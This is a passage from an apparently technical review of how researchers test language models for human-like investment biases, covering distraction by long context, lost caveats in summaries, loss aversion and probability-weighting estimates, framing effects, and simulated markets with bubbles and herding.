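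The result for the smaller model is convincing, though it is a base model, without the instruction training that commercial chatbots get. The evidence on stronger models is weaker. The fall for qwen3.8-max was not statistically significant, and a 27-billion-parameter model still moved by 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens, down from 10.5. Liu and Liu also found that removing real disclosures from twenty complete annual reports had no effect on the 27-billion-parameter model's judgement, whereas removing them from short excerpts moved it by 3.7 points. However, the estimate for excerpts is imprecise, and the other information in a complete report could rightly reduce the influence of a single paragraph.

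Limited capacity may be part of the cause, as it is in people. The Qwen3.5 model combines ordinary attention with a running summary of fixed size. Erasing the disclosure from that summary removed about two-thirds of the disclosure's influence, even though the original text was still available. But Llama-3.1-8B, which keeps no such summary, also lost its response to the disclosure.

The material that distracts AI models most may differ from what distracts people most. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that news from other industries distracted investors more than news from the company's own industry. Similar material was more distracting for qwen3.8-max. When the added text was other companies' risk disclosures, the target disclosure lowered the stated default probability by 4.3 points at 8,000 tokens. The smaller model showed no such difference. Liu and Liu treat the link to human inattention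 as an analogy and don't claim a shared mechanism.

### Position and irrelevant text

Older models had trouble with facts in the middle of a prompt. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy when the document with the answer was moved there. The researchers repeated the test on newer models, placing that document in five of 20 possible positions, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. In English, the gap ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 to 6.8 for a very small model. Accuracy varied less across positions when a model was allowed to reason at length.

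Even a gap of two points may overstate the effect, because noise alone would produce a gap between the highest and lowest of five averages. Li and colleagues used 500 questions per language. If moving the document changed 5% of the answers at random, as often for better as for worse, the expected gap would still be about 1.6 points.

These questions had a right answer. Liu and Liu tested a judgement, where position could matter more, and found that moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made practically no difference in an 8,000-token prompt. Lengthening the prompt to 32,000 tokens reduced the disclosure's influence.

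Separately, the order of the options can affect which one a model chooses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that order mattered mostly when two risky options were close in value to the model. Order therefore most distorts tests that look for the point where a model is indifferent between two gambles.

*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) measures distraction in questions about public companies. Its distraction rate is the share of correct answers that become wrong when irrelevant context is added. Some answers would change if the tester only repeated the question, so the rate needs to be compared with how often correct answers become wrong on repetition. The rate also doesn't separate the effect of the added text's content from the effect of its length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced irrelevant words with blank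 space, and the performance of two small open models still fell as the prompt grew. Commercial models were less affected.

### Losing facts before the decision

In practice, a model may never see the whole document. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, GPT-5.4 mini summarised 300 sections of quarterly reports and 297 earnings calls, and two other models then judged whether the outlook for the share was good, neutral or bad. Replacing the original with its summary changed the verdict in 31.5% of cases for the report sections and 24.9% for the calls, compared with 7.0% and 5.7% when the models reread the original.

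The summaries of the reports kept the headline results but dropped most of the qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the originals and 9% in the summaries. When a summary had changed the verdict, adding the missing context back restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when other facts from the same report were added. This resembles human overreaction to prominent news, although the context was lost during summarising, and the model making the decision used the information it was given.

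Models that search for their own information can also fail to retrieve facts they need. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a model answering financial queries fetched a missing fact in one of ten runs when the prompt only mentioned the fact, and in all ten when the prompt required it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not have this problem. Tests of such systems should record what information the model opened as well as what it decided.

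### The price-chart experiment

Bini and colleagues ran one experiment that involves attention, though they classify it as a test of preferences. It copies a 2022 study by Bose, Cordes and colleagues, in which people saw a chart of a share's price and decided how much of 1,000 monetary units to invest in it for a year, with the rest going into a safe bank account. The charts showed the 2017 prices of 1,000 randomly chosen American shares, and four people saw each chart. Bini and colleagues showed each chart four times to each of the six models that accept images.

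The main variable is visual salience, a weighted average of the share's daily returns:

$$VS=\sum_t w_t\,r_t$$

where r is the return on day t. An algorithm sets the weights w by estimating how much visual attention each return attracts on the chart. A share scores highly if its conspicuous days were good ones. People invested more in such shares, even after the researchers allowed for prospect theory and for an existing theory of salience.

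Bini and colleagues report that larger models depend more on visual salience than smaller ones. Their regressions give the following coefficients, where a positive number means that the model invests more when salience is higher:

| Family | Smaller model | Added effect in the larger model | Larger model, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.011 | +0.009 | −0.002 |
| Claude | −0.000 | +0.017 | +0.017 |
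| Gemini | −0.030 | +0.023 | −0.008 |

The added effect is positive in all three families, though not statistically significant for GPT. But only Claude 3 Opus ends up with a clearly positive coefficient, as humans do. The larger Gemini model still invests slightly less in shares with high salience, though the effect is weaker than in the smaller model. Bini and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' negative coefficients are rational, since other investors will have overpriced these shares. This interpretation is generous, because a model could avoid such charts for many other reasons.

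They call the variable a preference because Bose's team did, on the grounds that the weights act on returns much as decision weights act on outcomes in prospect theory. For people, attention seems the better heading, because the weights estimate where investors look, and an investor who overlooks the dull days of a chart is neglecting available information. The experiment doesn't settle the question, since it didn't measure what return the participants expected. If conspicuous good days also raise the forecast, the cause lies at least partly in beliefs.

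A tester could separate these explanations in a model by asking it for a forecast as well as an investment, and by giving it the same returns as a column of numbers. If the dependence on visual salience disappeared when the returns were given as numbers, the chart's appearance would be the cause. If it remained, the weights would reflect something in the returns themselves, and "visual" would be the wrong word. The heading under which the experiment is placed also affects the overall finding, because Bini and colleagues cite the experiment as support for their claim that larger models have more human-like preferences.

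## Testing risk preferences: loss aversion, probability weighting and ambiguity

Bini and colleagues base their claim that larger models have more human-like preferences mainly on short questions, which show the direction of a model's preferences but not their strength. Measuring the strength of loss aversion or probability weighting requires many bets with different stakes and a way to turn the answers into numbers.

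### From accepted bets to λ

Suppose a model considers a list of coin tosses. Each wins 6 dollars on heads, and the loss on tails rises from 1 dollar to 7. The model accepts the bets up to a loss of 4 and rejects the rest. If it values each dollar gained equally, and each dollar lost λ times as much, it is indifferent when the loss times λ equals 6. That point lies somewhere between 4 and 5 dollars, so λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and the simplest estimate is the midpoint:

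$$\lambda\approx\frac12\left(\frac65+\frac64\right)=1.35$$

The estimate assumes that value rises in proportion to the amount. If value rises with the square root of the amount instead, the same answers imply a λ between √1.2 and √1.5, with a midpoint of about 1.16.

A habit of rejecting bets can also look like loss aversion. Suppose a model weighs gains and losses equally but accepts a bet only if the gain exceeds the loss by more than 1.50 dollars. Against a gain of 6, it too accepts a loss of 4 and rejects a loss of 5, so its estimated λ is 1.35. Multiplying every amount by ten distinguishes it from a loss-averse model. It now accepts a loss of 50 against a gain of 60, and its estimate falls to 1.1, while a model with a true λ of 1.35 still accepts losses only up to 40.

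Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, allowed for such a habit when they tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They offered it separate coin tosses with a gain G and a loss L and fitted the rule

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_G G+b_L L)}},\qquad \lambda=-\frac{b_L}{b_G}$$

The term b₀ captures any general reluctance to bet, so λ measures only how the answers change with the amounts. In its normal state, the model showed little loss aversion. When Tak and colleagues shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with fear, it accepted a possible loss only if the possible gain reached a minimum, like the model with the 1.50-dollar habit.

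When a prompt told the model to feel fear, it rejected every bet, so any sufficiently high λ fits its answers equally well. To plot a line anyway, Tak and colleagues set λ at 1.05 times the highest gain-to-loss ratio the model had rejected. A list whose best bet offered a gain of three times the possible loss would therefore give a λ of 3.15, and a more generous list would give a higher one.

### Fitting several parameters at once

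A fuller method estimates loss aversion, curvature and probability weighting together. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 35 pairs of lotteries that the economists Tomomi Tanaka, Colin Camerer and Quang Nguyen had designed for a study in Vietnam. In each pair, option K is the safer lottery and option U is the riskier one.

| Series | Option K | Option U | What changes |
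|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 pairs) | 30% chance of 40 dollars, otherwise 10 | 10% chance of a prize, otherwise 5 | The prize rises from 68 to 1,700 |
| 2 (14 pairs) | 90% chance of 40, otherwise 30 | 70% chance of a prize, otherwise 5 | The prize rises from 54 to 130 |
| 3 (7 pairs) | Even chance of winning 25 or losing 4 at first | Even chance of winning 30 or losing 21 at first | K gets worse and U's loss shrinks to 11 |

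Someone who maximises the expected payoff switches to U in series 1 when the prize reaches 150, and chooses U throughout series 2. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last switches later in both series. Someone who overweights small chances and underweights large ones switches earlier in series 1 and later in series 2. Comparing the two series therefore separates utility curvature from probability weighting.

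The estimation works as follows:

1. A program guesses the exponent α, the loss aversion coefficient λ and the weighting parameter γ, and uses them to calculate the prospect-theory value V of each lottery.
2. It converts the difference in value within each pair into a probability of choosing K.
3. It calculates how likely the model's actual answers would be if those probabilities were right.
4. It adjusts the guesses until that likelihood is as high as possible. The result is the maximum likelihood estimate.

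In symbols, if a model chose K in n of N runs on pair i, the program maximises

$$\ln L=\sum_i\left[n_i\ln P_i+(N-n_i)\ln(1-P_i)\right],\qquad P_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu\,[V_i(K)-V_i(U)]}}$$

The parameter μ measures how consistently the model chooses the option it values more. If μ is close to zero, its choices are nearly random.

Wang and colleagues fixed μ at 1, so erratic choices have to affect the estimates of the other parameters. In the second pair of series 3, K offers an even chance of winning or losing 4 dollars, and U an even chance of winning 30 or losing 21. The formula predicts that a model with undistorted preferences will choose U 99% of the time. If an erratic model with undistorted preferences chose U only 75% of the time, and λ and γ stayed at 1, the program would estimate α at about 0.68, which would wrongly indicate diminishing sensitivity.

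Estimating μ as well solves that problem but can create another. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options, so doubling λ has the same effect as doubling μ. Ge and colleagues used only pairs whose outcomes were all gains or all losses. Their standard fit gave several reasoning models a λ of 1,000, the highest value it allowed. They therefore preferred a version without λ, which has one consistency parameter for gains and another for losses. For their human participants, the standard version gave an α of 0.04, which is extreme risk aversion, while the preferred version gave 0.87 from the same answers.

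### Estimates of loss aversion

Wang and colleagues asked each model each of the 35 questions 256 times. They told the five open models to answer without reasoning, and let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash reason but not calculate expected values. They accepted a fit only if the predicted probability of choosing K was within 20 percentage points of the observed share on average and McFadden's R² was at least 0.10. This R² is 0 if prospect theory predicts choices no better than a coin toss and 1 if it predicts them perfectly.

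| | α | λ | γ | Average error | R² | Meets both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Vietnam | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 | Yes |
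| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |

Qwen2.5-14B has the λ closest to the human value, but it fails both thresholds, so the theory describes its choices too poorly for that value to be very informative. Qwen2.5-7B passes, even though its λ of 0.01 implies that losses barely affect its choices.

The program searched for λ only between 0.01 and 4.00. An estimate at either limit means that the fit was still improving when the search stopped, so it shows at most the direction in which the best value lies. GPT-5-Mini's estimate of 4.00 could come from choosing K almost every time. If value is linear in money, a respondent who chose K in all seven pairs of series 3 would need a λ above 9.6, which is outside the search range. Because K was always the safer option, a bias toward the letter K would also look like caution.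 Swapping the labels in half the runs would rule this out.

The estimates away from the limits are also rough. With straight-line values, anyone whose λ is between 0.3 and 1.5 should make the same seven choices in series 3. The gap between the estimates for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B therefore depends mostly on how often their answers varied between runs, and on the formula's assumption about what that variation means.

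A low R² doesn't prove that prospect theory is wrong about a model either. If a model chose its preferred option in 70% of runs on every question, even perfect predictions of those percentages would give an R² of only 0.12. Qwen2.5-7B's tiny average error and low R² are consistent with accurate predictions of choices that vary between runs.

More recently, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested nine chat models, which were free to reason, on gambles with stakes from £0.20 to £12. For each model, 30 simulated participants each made 90 choices between an even-chance gamble and a sure amount. In 30 of those choices, the gamble could win or lose money and the sure amount was zero. Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ from these mixed gambles ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and seven of the nine were between 1.03 and 1.19.

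The models with the highest and lowest λ values made the least orderly choices. Llama 4 Maverick, with a λ of 1.59, accepted 32% of the gambles that were better on average than the sure amount and 23% of those that were worse. No version of prospect theory fitted its choices well. GPT-4o mini, with a λ of 0.88, accepted 54% of the worse gambles. Five models with λ values between 1.03 and 1.08, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, accepted at least 94% of the better gambles and at most 10% of the worse ones.

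A λ slightly above 1 may not indicate loss aversion. In a second task, about buying shares before a news event, both models' choices followed the expected payoff almost perfectly in most versions. In three of the six combinations of model and version, the model declined every bet whose possible gain and loss were equal. Any λ slightly above 1 fits that behaviour. The program returned 1.106, which Marks and Vollberg reported but warned readers not to interpret.

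λ needs to be read together with the exponents, as the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. Its λ was 1.19, but its exponent was 0.97 for gains and 0.91 for losses, so the weight it gives to losses grows more slowly with their size than the weight it gives to gains. According to the fitted formula, it should usually refuse a bet to win £1.10 or lose £1, but usually accept one to win £11 or lose £10.

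Marks and Vollberg conclude that the models are much less loss averse than people, for whom they cite λ values of 2.25 and 1.96. But researchers dispute how loss averse people are, especially at stakes of a few dollars, so the models might be close to typical people on these bets.

The results differed when Marks and Vollberg asked the models how winning or losing an amount would feel. With each outcome in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave large gains the maximum positive rating but large losses only about half the maximum negative rating. In further tests on two of the models, this asymmetry mostly disappeared when all the outcomes were shown together. A tester who asks about feelings and one who offers bets could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

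Researchers can also test for loss aversion using prices for ordinary objects, because it is one explanation of why people usually demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Tak and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-4B, whose selling prices were below its buying prices. They suggest that training to be helpful makes models reluctant to ask for a high price. If so, the result reflects that reluctance more than how the model weighs losses.

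### Probability weighting

In Wang and colleagues' table, only Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini-2.5-Flash met the thresholds with no estimate at a limit. All three overweight small chances, as people do, but only Mistral-7B does so more strongly than the people in Vietnam. GPT-5-Mini's γ of 2.89 implies it treats a 10% chance as about 0.1%. A simpler explanation for this estimate is that the model rarely chose U in series 1, however large the prize.

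Tak and colleagues measured probability weighting by looking for the sure amount that Qwen3-4B valued the same as a lottery. For a model that values money linearly, the decision weight on a 10% chance of 100 dollars is 0.10 if the model values the lottery at 10 dollars, and 0.14 if it values it at 14 dollars. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B's weights were close to the stated probabilities.

The fitted values can be misleading even when the fit is nearly perfect. Ge and colleagues estimated an α of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81 for GPT-5.1, which suggests mild risk aversion and overweighting of small chances. For Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open reasoning model, they estimated 1.33 and 1.16, which suggests risk seeking and underweighting of small chances. But both sets of values predict that the model will choose the option with the higher expected payoff in all three of the study's lottery pairs. Three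 pairs are too few to determine how a model weighs probabilities.

Bini and colleagues posed a choice between a certain 5 dollars and a 0.001 chance of 5,000 dollars. Most people take the long shot when the amounts are gains and the certain option when they are losses. This was the only question on which all four large models gave some answers in the "other" group.

Some of these "other" answers could still fit prospect theory. A respondent with Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 who doesn't distort probabilities would value a certain 5 dollars at 4.1 and a 0.001 chance of 5,000 dollars at 1.8, and so would take the certain gain and gamble on the loss. This reverses the human pattern and presumably counts as "other", because a consistently risk-averse investor would choose the certain option both times. Reporting the exact pairs of choices would be more informative than the label.

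### When words replace percentages

Financial documents often say that something is "likely" without giving a number. To see how this affects the parameters, Wang and colleagues first worked out what 14 such expressions meant to each model. They offered the model a choice between a stated chance of 100 dollars and a prize described as, for example, "likely", and varied the stated chance until the model chose each option half the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, "likely" meant a 65% chance, while people in an earlier study had put it at 80%.

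For each of the five open models, they then replaced the probabilities in the lotteries with the closest pair of expressions. They ran four rounds, using the words in different combinations of options and series. Qwen2.5-32B's λ was 1.21 with numbers and ranged from 0.95 to 2.01 with words. Mistral-7B's was 0.57 with numbers and ranged from 0.01 to 2.26 with words. Wang and colleagues conclude that rewording the lotteries changes a model's fitted preferences even when the probabilities stay the same.

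The first round is a reason to be careful about that conclusion. It changed the wording only in series 1 and 2, which contain no losses, yet Qwen2.5-7B's λ rose from 0.01 to 4.00. The 95% interval for the new value covered the entire search range, so the data contained practically no information about λ. In the same round, α fell to its lower limit of 0.01, where the formula gives all gains nearly the same value. Earlier choices stayed in the prompt, so the new wording could also have influenced later answers about losses.

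Some of the rewritten lotteries were also contradictory. For Llama-3.1-8B, the closest match for a 30% chance of 40 dollars and a 70% chance of 10 was a "likely" win of 40 and an "almost certain" win of 10. Only one of the two can happen, so both descriptions can't be true. A change in the model's choices may be a reaction to this contradiction.

### Choices between options of equal value

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly rational answers to none of the six. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku gave mostly rational answers to three and mostly human-like answers to the other three.

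As in Problems 11 and 12, the options within each question on probability weighting or ambiguity have the same expected payoff, if the unknown urn is treated as an even chance. A risk-neutral model's answers to three of the six questions may therefore depend on how it breaks ties.

Ge and colleagues avoided such ties. One pair, for example, sets an 80% chance of 5,000 dollars against a certain 3,500, so the gamble is worth 500 more on average. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs, presented as gains and as losses. They also varied the order of the options and the request for an explanation, and in some versions replaced the probabilities with a list of past payoffs. The choices of leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a rule that maximises the expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models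 such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people.

However, the conversational models did not imitate people well. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most similar to the human participants, with a correlation of only 0.42. Changing gains into losses also affected the conversational models more than it affected people.

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) argues that the story around a gamble affects models' choices more than the numbers do. Five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, chose between three options worth half a point on average: a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two. Each story had one version that offered gains and one that offered protection from losses, and each model saw each version 25 times.

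| Scenario | Safe option, gain version | Safe option, loss version | Riskiest option, gain version | Riskiest option, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company merger | 62% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | 5% | 0% |
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | 1% | 86% |

Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in the loss version of each scenario. The models took more risks in the loss version of the championship game, fewer in the loss version of the career scenario, and about the same in both versions of the merger. In a border dispute between two states, they chose the safe option, negotiation, in 68% of gain versions and 25% of loss versions. Payne concludes that the models have learned from language how people approach risk in each setting.

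A simpler explanation for the championship result is that a coach wants to win the game, not to maximise points. In the gain version the score is tied with two minutes left, so even a certain half-point lead could be enough. In the loss version the team is 15 points behind, and only a gamble gives it any chance of a comeback. GPT-4o gave this reason when it chose the riskiest play. Someone who cared only about the chance of winning could make the same choices without being loss averse or having an S-shaped value function.

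Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 versions without a story, written in mathematical notation, and the framing effect vanished. When the models could say that the options were equally good, o3 did so every time and GPT-4o did so in 98% of runs. However, o3's written reasoning treated value as rising linearly, which amounts to risk neutrality. If the problem specified this, indifference was the correct answer, and the comparison can't show that the story caused the framing effect.

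When Payne required a choice, both models took the certain option every time. Marks and Vollberg found a similar but weaker tendency. When a gamble and a sure amount had the same expected value, eight of their nine models accepted the gamble in only 11–38% of trials. Expected utility theory allows for this kind of risk aversion.

### Ambiguity and narrow framing

Tak and colleagues tested ambiguity aversion by offering Qwen3-4B two bets with the same prize, one with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. The model chose the known bet almost every time. This could be ambiguity aversion, but the model may instead have estimated the unknown chance at one half, which creates another tie, and then chosen the option that is easier to defend. Paying slightly more for a win on the unknown bet, and repeating the choice for both colours, would separate the two explanations.

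Wang and colleagues' exercise with probability words offers some indirect evidence that models avoid vague odds even when the options are not otherwise equal. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-Mini both preferred a stated 5% chance of 100 dollars to a prize described as "possible", a word people had put at 60%. Either these models treated "possible" as a tiny chance, or they gave up a much better chance of winning to get a definite number. Asking each model what percentage it associates with the word would help show which explanation is right.

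There is less evidence on narrow framing. Bini and colleagues asked about driving to save 5 dollars on a cheap or an expensive calculator. The human mistake is to drive only for the cheaper one. Some of Claude 3 Opus's answers were classed as "other", meaning neither rational nor the human mistake. If making the same choice for both calculators counts as rational, the model must sometimes have chosen to drive only for the more expensive one.

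The question doesn't test whether a model judges each new risk on its own, the habit that matters most for investors. Marks and Vollberg came closer by showing two models a long list of gambles in a single prompt. Someone who considered the gambles together would see that gains on some would offset losses on others, and should become more willing to bet. Instead, Kimi K2.5's λ rose from 1.07 when it saw each gamble separately to 1.28 when it saw the list, while GPT-5 nano's stayed at about 1.01. But nothing suggests that the models were meant to add the gambles up. A direct test would describe a client's existing investments and ask whether to add a particular bet.

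### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in what a model may do before it chooses, whether calculation alone can determine the choice, and what counts as human-like.

| Study | Reasoning before the choice | Expected payoffs of the options | What counts as human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues | None, since the answer comes first | Equal in three of the six questions | The most common human pattern |
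| Wang and colleagues | Forbidden, or allowed without calculating expected values | Mostly different | Parameters close to human values |
| Ge and colleagues | Built into the reasoning models | Different | Correlation with participants' choices |
| Marks and Vollberg | Allowed | Mostly different | λ close to human estimates |
| Tak and colleagues | Switched on for the main results | Different, except in the ambiguity test | Parameters and shifts like those in human studies |
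| Payne | Allowed | Equal | More risk-taking to avoid losses |

A model's measured loss aversion (λ) seems to depend a good deal on whether it is allowed to calculate. GPT-5-Mini's λ hit the upper limit when Wang and colleagues barred it from calculating expected values, while the related GPT-5 nano had a λ of 1.03 when Marks and Vollberg let it reason freely. The comparison is imperfect because the models and the lotteries also differ. Wang and colleagues imposed the ban to imitate experiments that ask people for quick, intuitive answers, and they accept that it may hide what a model can do. The ban makes sense for simulating such participants, but a model being screened as an adviser should be tested under the conditions in which customers will use it.

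Calculating expected value helps a model choose only if the options differ in expected value. This may explain why Payne found no systematic difference between models that reason at length and the others, while Ge and colleagues found a large one. In Payne's merger and career scenarios, most of the written rationales included expected-value calculations, but the options were equal in value, so the models had to choose based on the story. In Ge and colleagues' pairs, the same calculation identifies a better option.

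The type and age of the models matter too. Bini and colleagues' twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, before most developers trained models to reason at length. Five of Marks and Vollberg's nine models are newer, and their choices nearly always followed the expected payoff. Even if larger models in 2024 had more human-like preferences than smaller ones, the same may not be true of reasoning models.

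The same model can also get opposite labels under different definitions of "human-like". In the championship game, GPT-4o shifted almost as far as possible in the direction that prospect theory predicts. In the career scenario it shifted the other way, and in the mathematical version it did not shift. A tester who used only the championship game would have labelled it strongly human-like.

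## Testing whole investment decisions and simulated markets

Short questions try to isolate one category at a time, but an investment decision usually involves several, which can conflict. If an investor's share has risen by 20%, extrapolation encourages keeping it, while diminishing sensitivity encourages selling to lock in the gain. Separate scores for the two tendencies don't show which has more influence on the decision, so a tester has to let the model trade. A trading task also shows whether a model acts on its own forecasts.

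### Selling winners and keeping losers

The economist Terrance Odean devised the usual measure of the disposition effect. Using American data from 1987 to 1993, he found that investors sold winning shares at a higher rate than losing ones, as *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) recounts. *Does social media information affect individual investor disposition effect?* (2026) gives his formulas for the proportions of gains realised (PGR) and losses realised (PLR):

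$$PGR=\frac{\text{realised gains}}{\text{realised gains}+\text{paper gains}},\qquad PLR=\frac{\text{realised losses}}{\text{realised losses}+\text{paper losses}}$$

A realised gain is a holding the investor sold for more than it cost, and a paper gain is one the investor could have sold at a profit but kept. The disposition effect is the proportion of gains realised (PGR) minus the proportion of losses realised (PLR).

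Suppose an investor holds shares in ten companies, six worth more than they cost and four worth less, and sells three winners and one loser. The investor has sold 3/6, or 50%, of the winners (PGR) and 1/4, or 25%, of the losers (PLR), so the disposition effect is 25 percentage points. Counting sales alone would be misleading. After a strong year, the same investor might hold eight winners and two losers, and sell four winners and one loser. Most of the sales are winners, but both proportions are 50%, so there is no disposition effect.

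A positive figure doesn't always indicate a mistake. The investor may expect the winners to fall back, or may sell them because they have grown to make up too much of the portfolio.

Malberg and colleagues test for the disposition effect with a single question. The model is told that it owns two assets, one of which has risen and the other fallen by 10–50%, and it rates on a seven-point scale which it would rather sell. A second version swaps the assets, so that a preference for one of them isn't mistaken for the effect. The test is easy to score, but the model has no trading history and its answer has no consequences.

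*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* has models place orders instead. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B submitted more sell than buy orders when the price was above what they had paid, and more buy than sell orders when it was below. If a share still showed a profit but had fallen from its all-time high, GPT-4o and Llama sold slightly less and bought more. The paper attributes the pattern to loss aversion, but a trader who expected prices to rebound would also buy after a fall.

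### A laboratory market with a known value

It is easier to tell a mistake from a reasonable forecast when the tester knows what the share is worth. In 1988, Vernon Smith and colleagues described a laboratory market in which the experimenter sets the dividends and so knows the value. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, adapted it for fourteen language models. In the basic version, twenty agents that all run on the same model start with 100 units of cash and four shares each, and trade for 20 rounds. Cash earns 5% a round. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and after the last round the experimenters buy back all shares at a fixed price. The fundamental value is the average dividend divided by the interest rate:

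$$FV=\frac{0.7}{0.05}=14$$

For the value to stay constant, the buyback price must also be 14. Someone who holds a share through the last round then expects to end up with 14.7, the same amount that 14 in cash would become.

In each round, the agents write down their plans, forecast the price and submit orders. A program then finds the price at which the most shares change hands. If three buyers bid 18, 15 and 13 for one share each, and three sellers ask 12, 15 and 17, the price is 15, because two shares can trade at that price and at most one at any other.

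Human traders in such markets often push the price far above the fundamental value before it crashes. Averaged over all the models, prices followed the same course, but the models differed enormously:

| Model running all the agents | Mean squared gap between price and 14 | Typical gap (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 7.0 |
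| Qwen 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The two Llama models have the same developer and the same number of parameters, yet one produced the worst bubble and the other almost none. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) had found that model traders tend to price shares near their fundamental value. The table suggests such results depend heavily on which models researchers choose.

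A bubble doesn't prove that each trader misjudged the share's value. Paying 18 for something worth 14 is profitable if somebody will pay 20 in the next round, and during bubbles the agents wrote about riding the trend. The best action therefore depends on the other traders. Here they were copies of the same model, so they were unlikely to correct a shared quirk. Ouyang and Sui also ran markets with twelve agents from each of two models. In several, mispricing fell between the levels each model produced alone, but in some it was about as bad as with the more bubble-prone model.

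### Forecasts and trades in the same market

Ouyang and Sui report a disposition effect in all their models. Agents were more likely to be net sellers when the last price was above their average purchase price. But the researchers set the purchase price of the initial shares at 14, which is also their true value. Until an agent buys more, any share showing a gain is therefore overpriced, and selling it is sensible. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for each agent's price forecasts. This only partly addresses the problem, because an agent can expect a high price next round and still think it prudent to sell a share for 20 when it is worth 14. A cleaner test would give some agents a purchase price of 10 and others 18 and keep everything else the same, so that any difference in selling came from the purchase price.

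The agents also extrapolated from price changes. After a 10% rise, their forecast was about 1.2 percentage points higher for the current round and 6.1 points higher for ten rounds later. Ouyang and Sui describe this as extrapolation that grows with the horizon, but the second forecast covers about ten times as many rounds, so the expected gain per round is smaller. Expecting a rise to continue for a round or two may have been correct, because prices tended to rise after rounds with more bids than offers. The longer forecasts are harder to defend because the share is always worth 14.

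They say that these patterns appear at every level of mispricing. But in DeepSeek V3's own market, the price almost never left 14. There were hardly any gains to realise or trends to extrapolate, so the evidence must come mainly from the other markets.

The agents' positions responded strongly to their forecasts, whereas surveys matched with portfolios show that human investors who expect higher returns hold only slightly more shares. Ouyang and Sui suggest that the agents' strong response is partly mechanical, because the forecast becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its order. A tester could check this by asking for the forecast in a separate call. If the response weakened, its original strength would be partly a result of asking for the forecast and order together.

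### When following the crowd is correct

Herding means ignoring one's own information to copy others. In the standard experiment, each trader gets a private signal about whether a share is worth 100 or 0. A white signal points to 100 and a blue one to 0, and each is right 70% of the time. Traders act in turn and see what earlier traders did.

Suppose the price is fixed at 50 and the first two traders buy, each following their own white signal. A third trader with a blue signal now has two pieces of evidence in favour and one against, so the odds that the share is worth 100 are

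$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}=\frac{7}{3}$$

which is a 70% chance. The share is worth 70 on average, so the trader should buy despite the blue signal. The same is true of everyone who follows, and their purchases no longer reveal anything about their signals. This is an information cascade. It can start by bad luck, because even when the share is worthless, the first two signals are both white 9% of the time.

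If the price responds fully to each trade, it reaches 84.5 after two purchases. The third trader's estimate is still 70, so selling is correct and no cascade should start. In a third version, the market maker who sets the price believes there is only a 15% chance of any news, and so moves the price slowly. Traders who receive a signal know that there is news, so they may be right to follow the crowd.

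Hansen and Lee (2025) ran all three versions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*. For two versions they had human results from Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, who had tested 32 finance professionals in London. Participants said what they would do with each signal before learning which one they would get, so the researchers could see whether the signal changed the decision. The last two columns show how often participants would buy on white and sell on blue.

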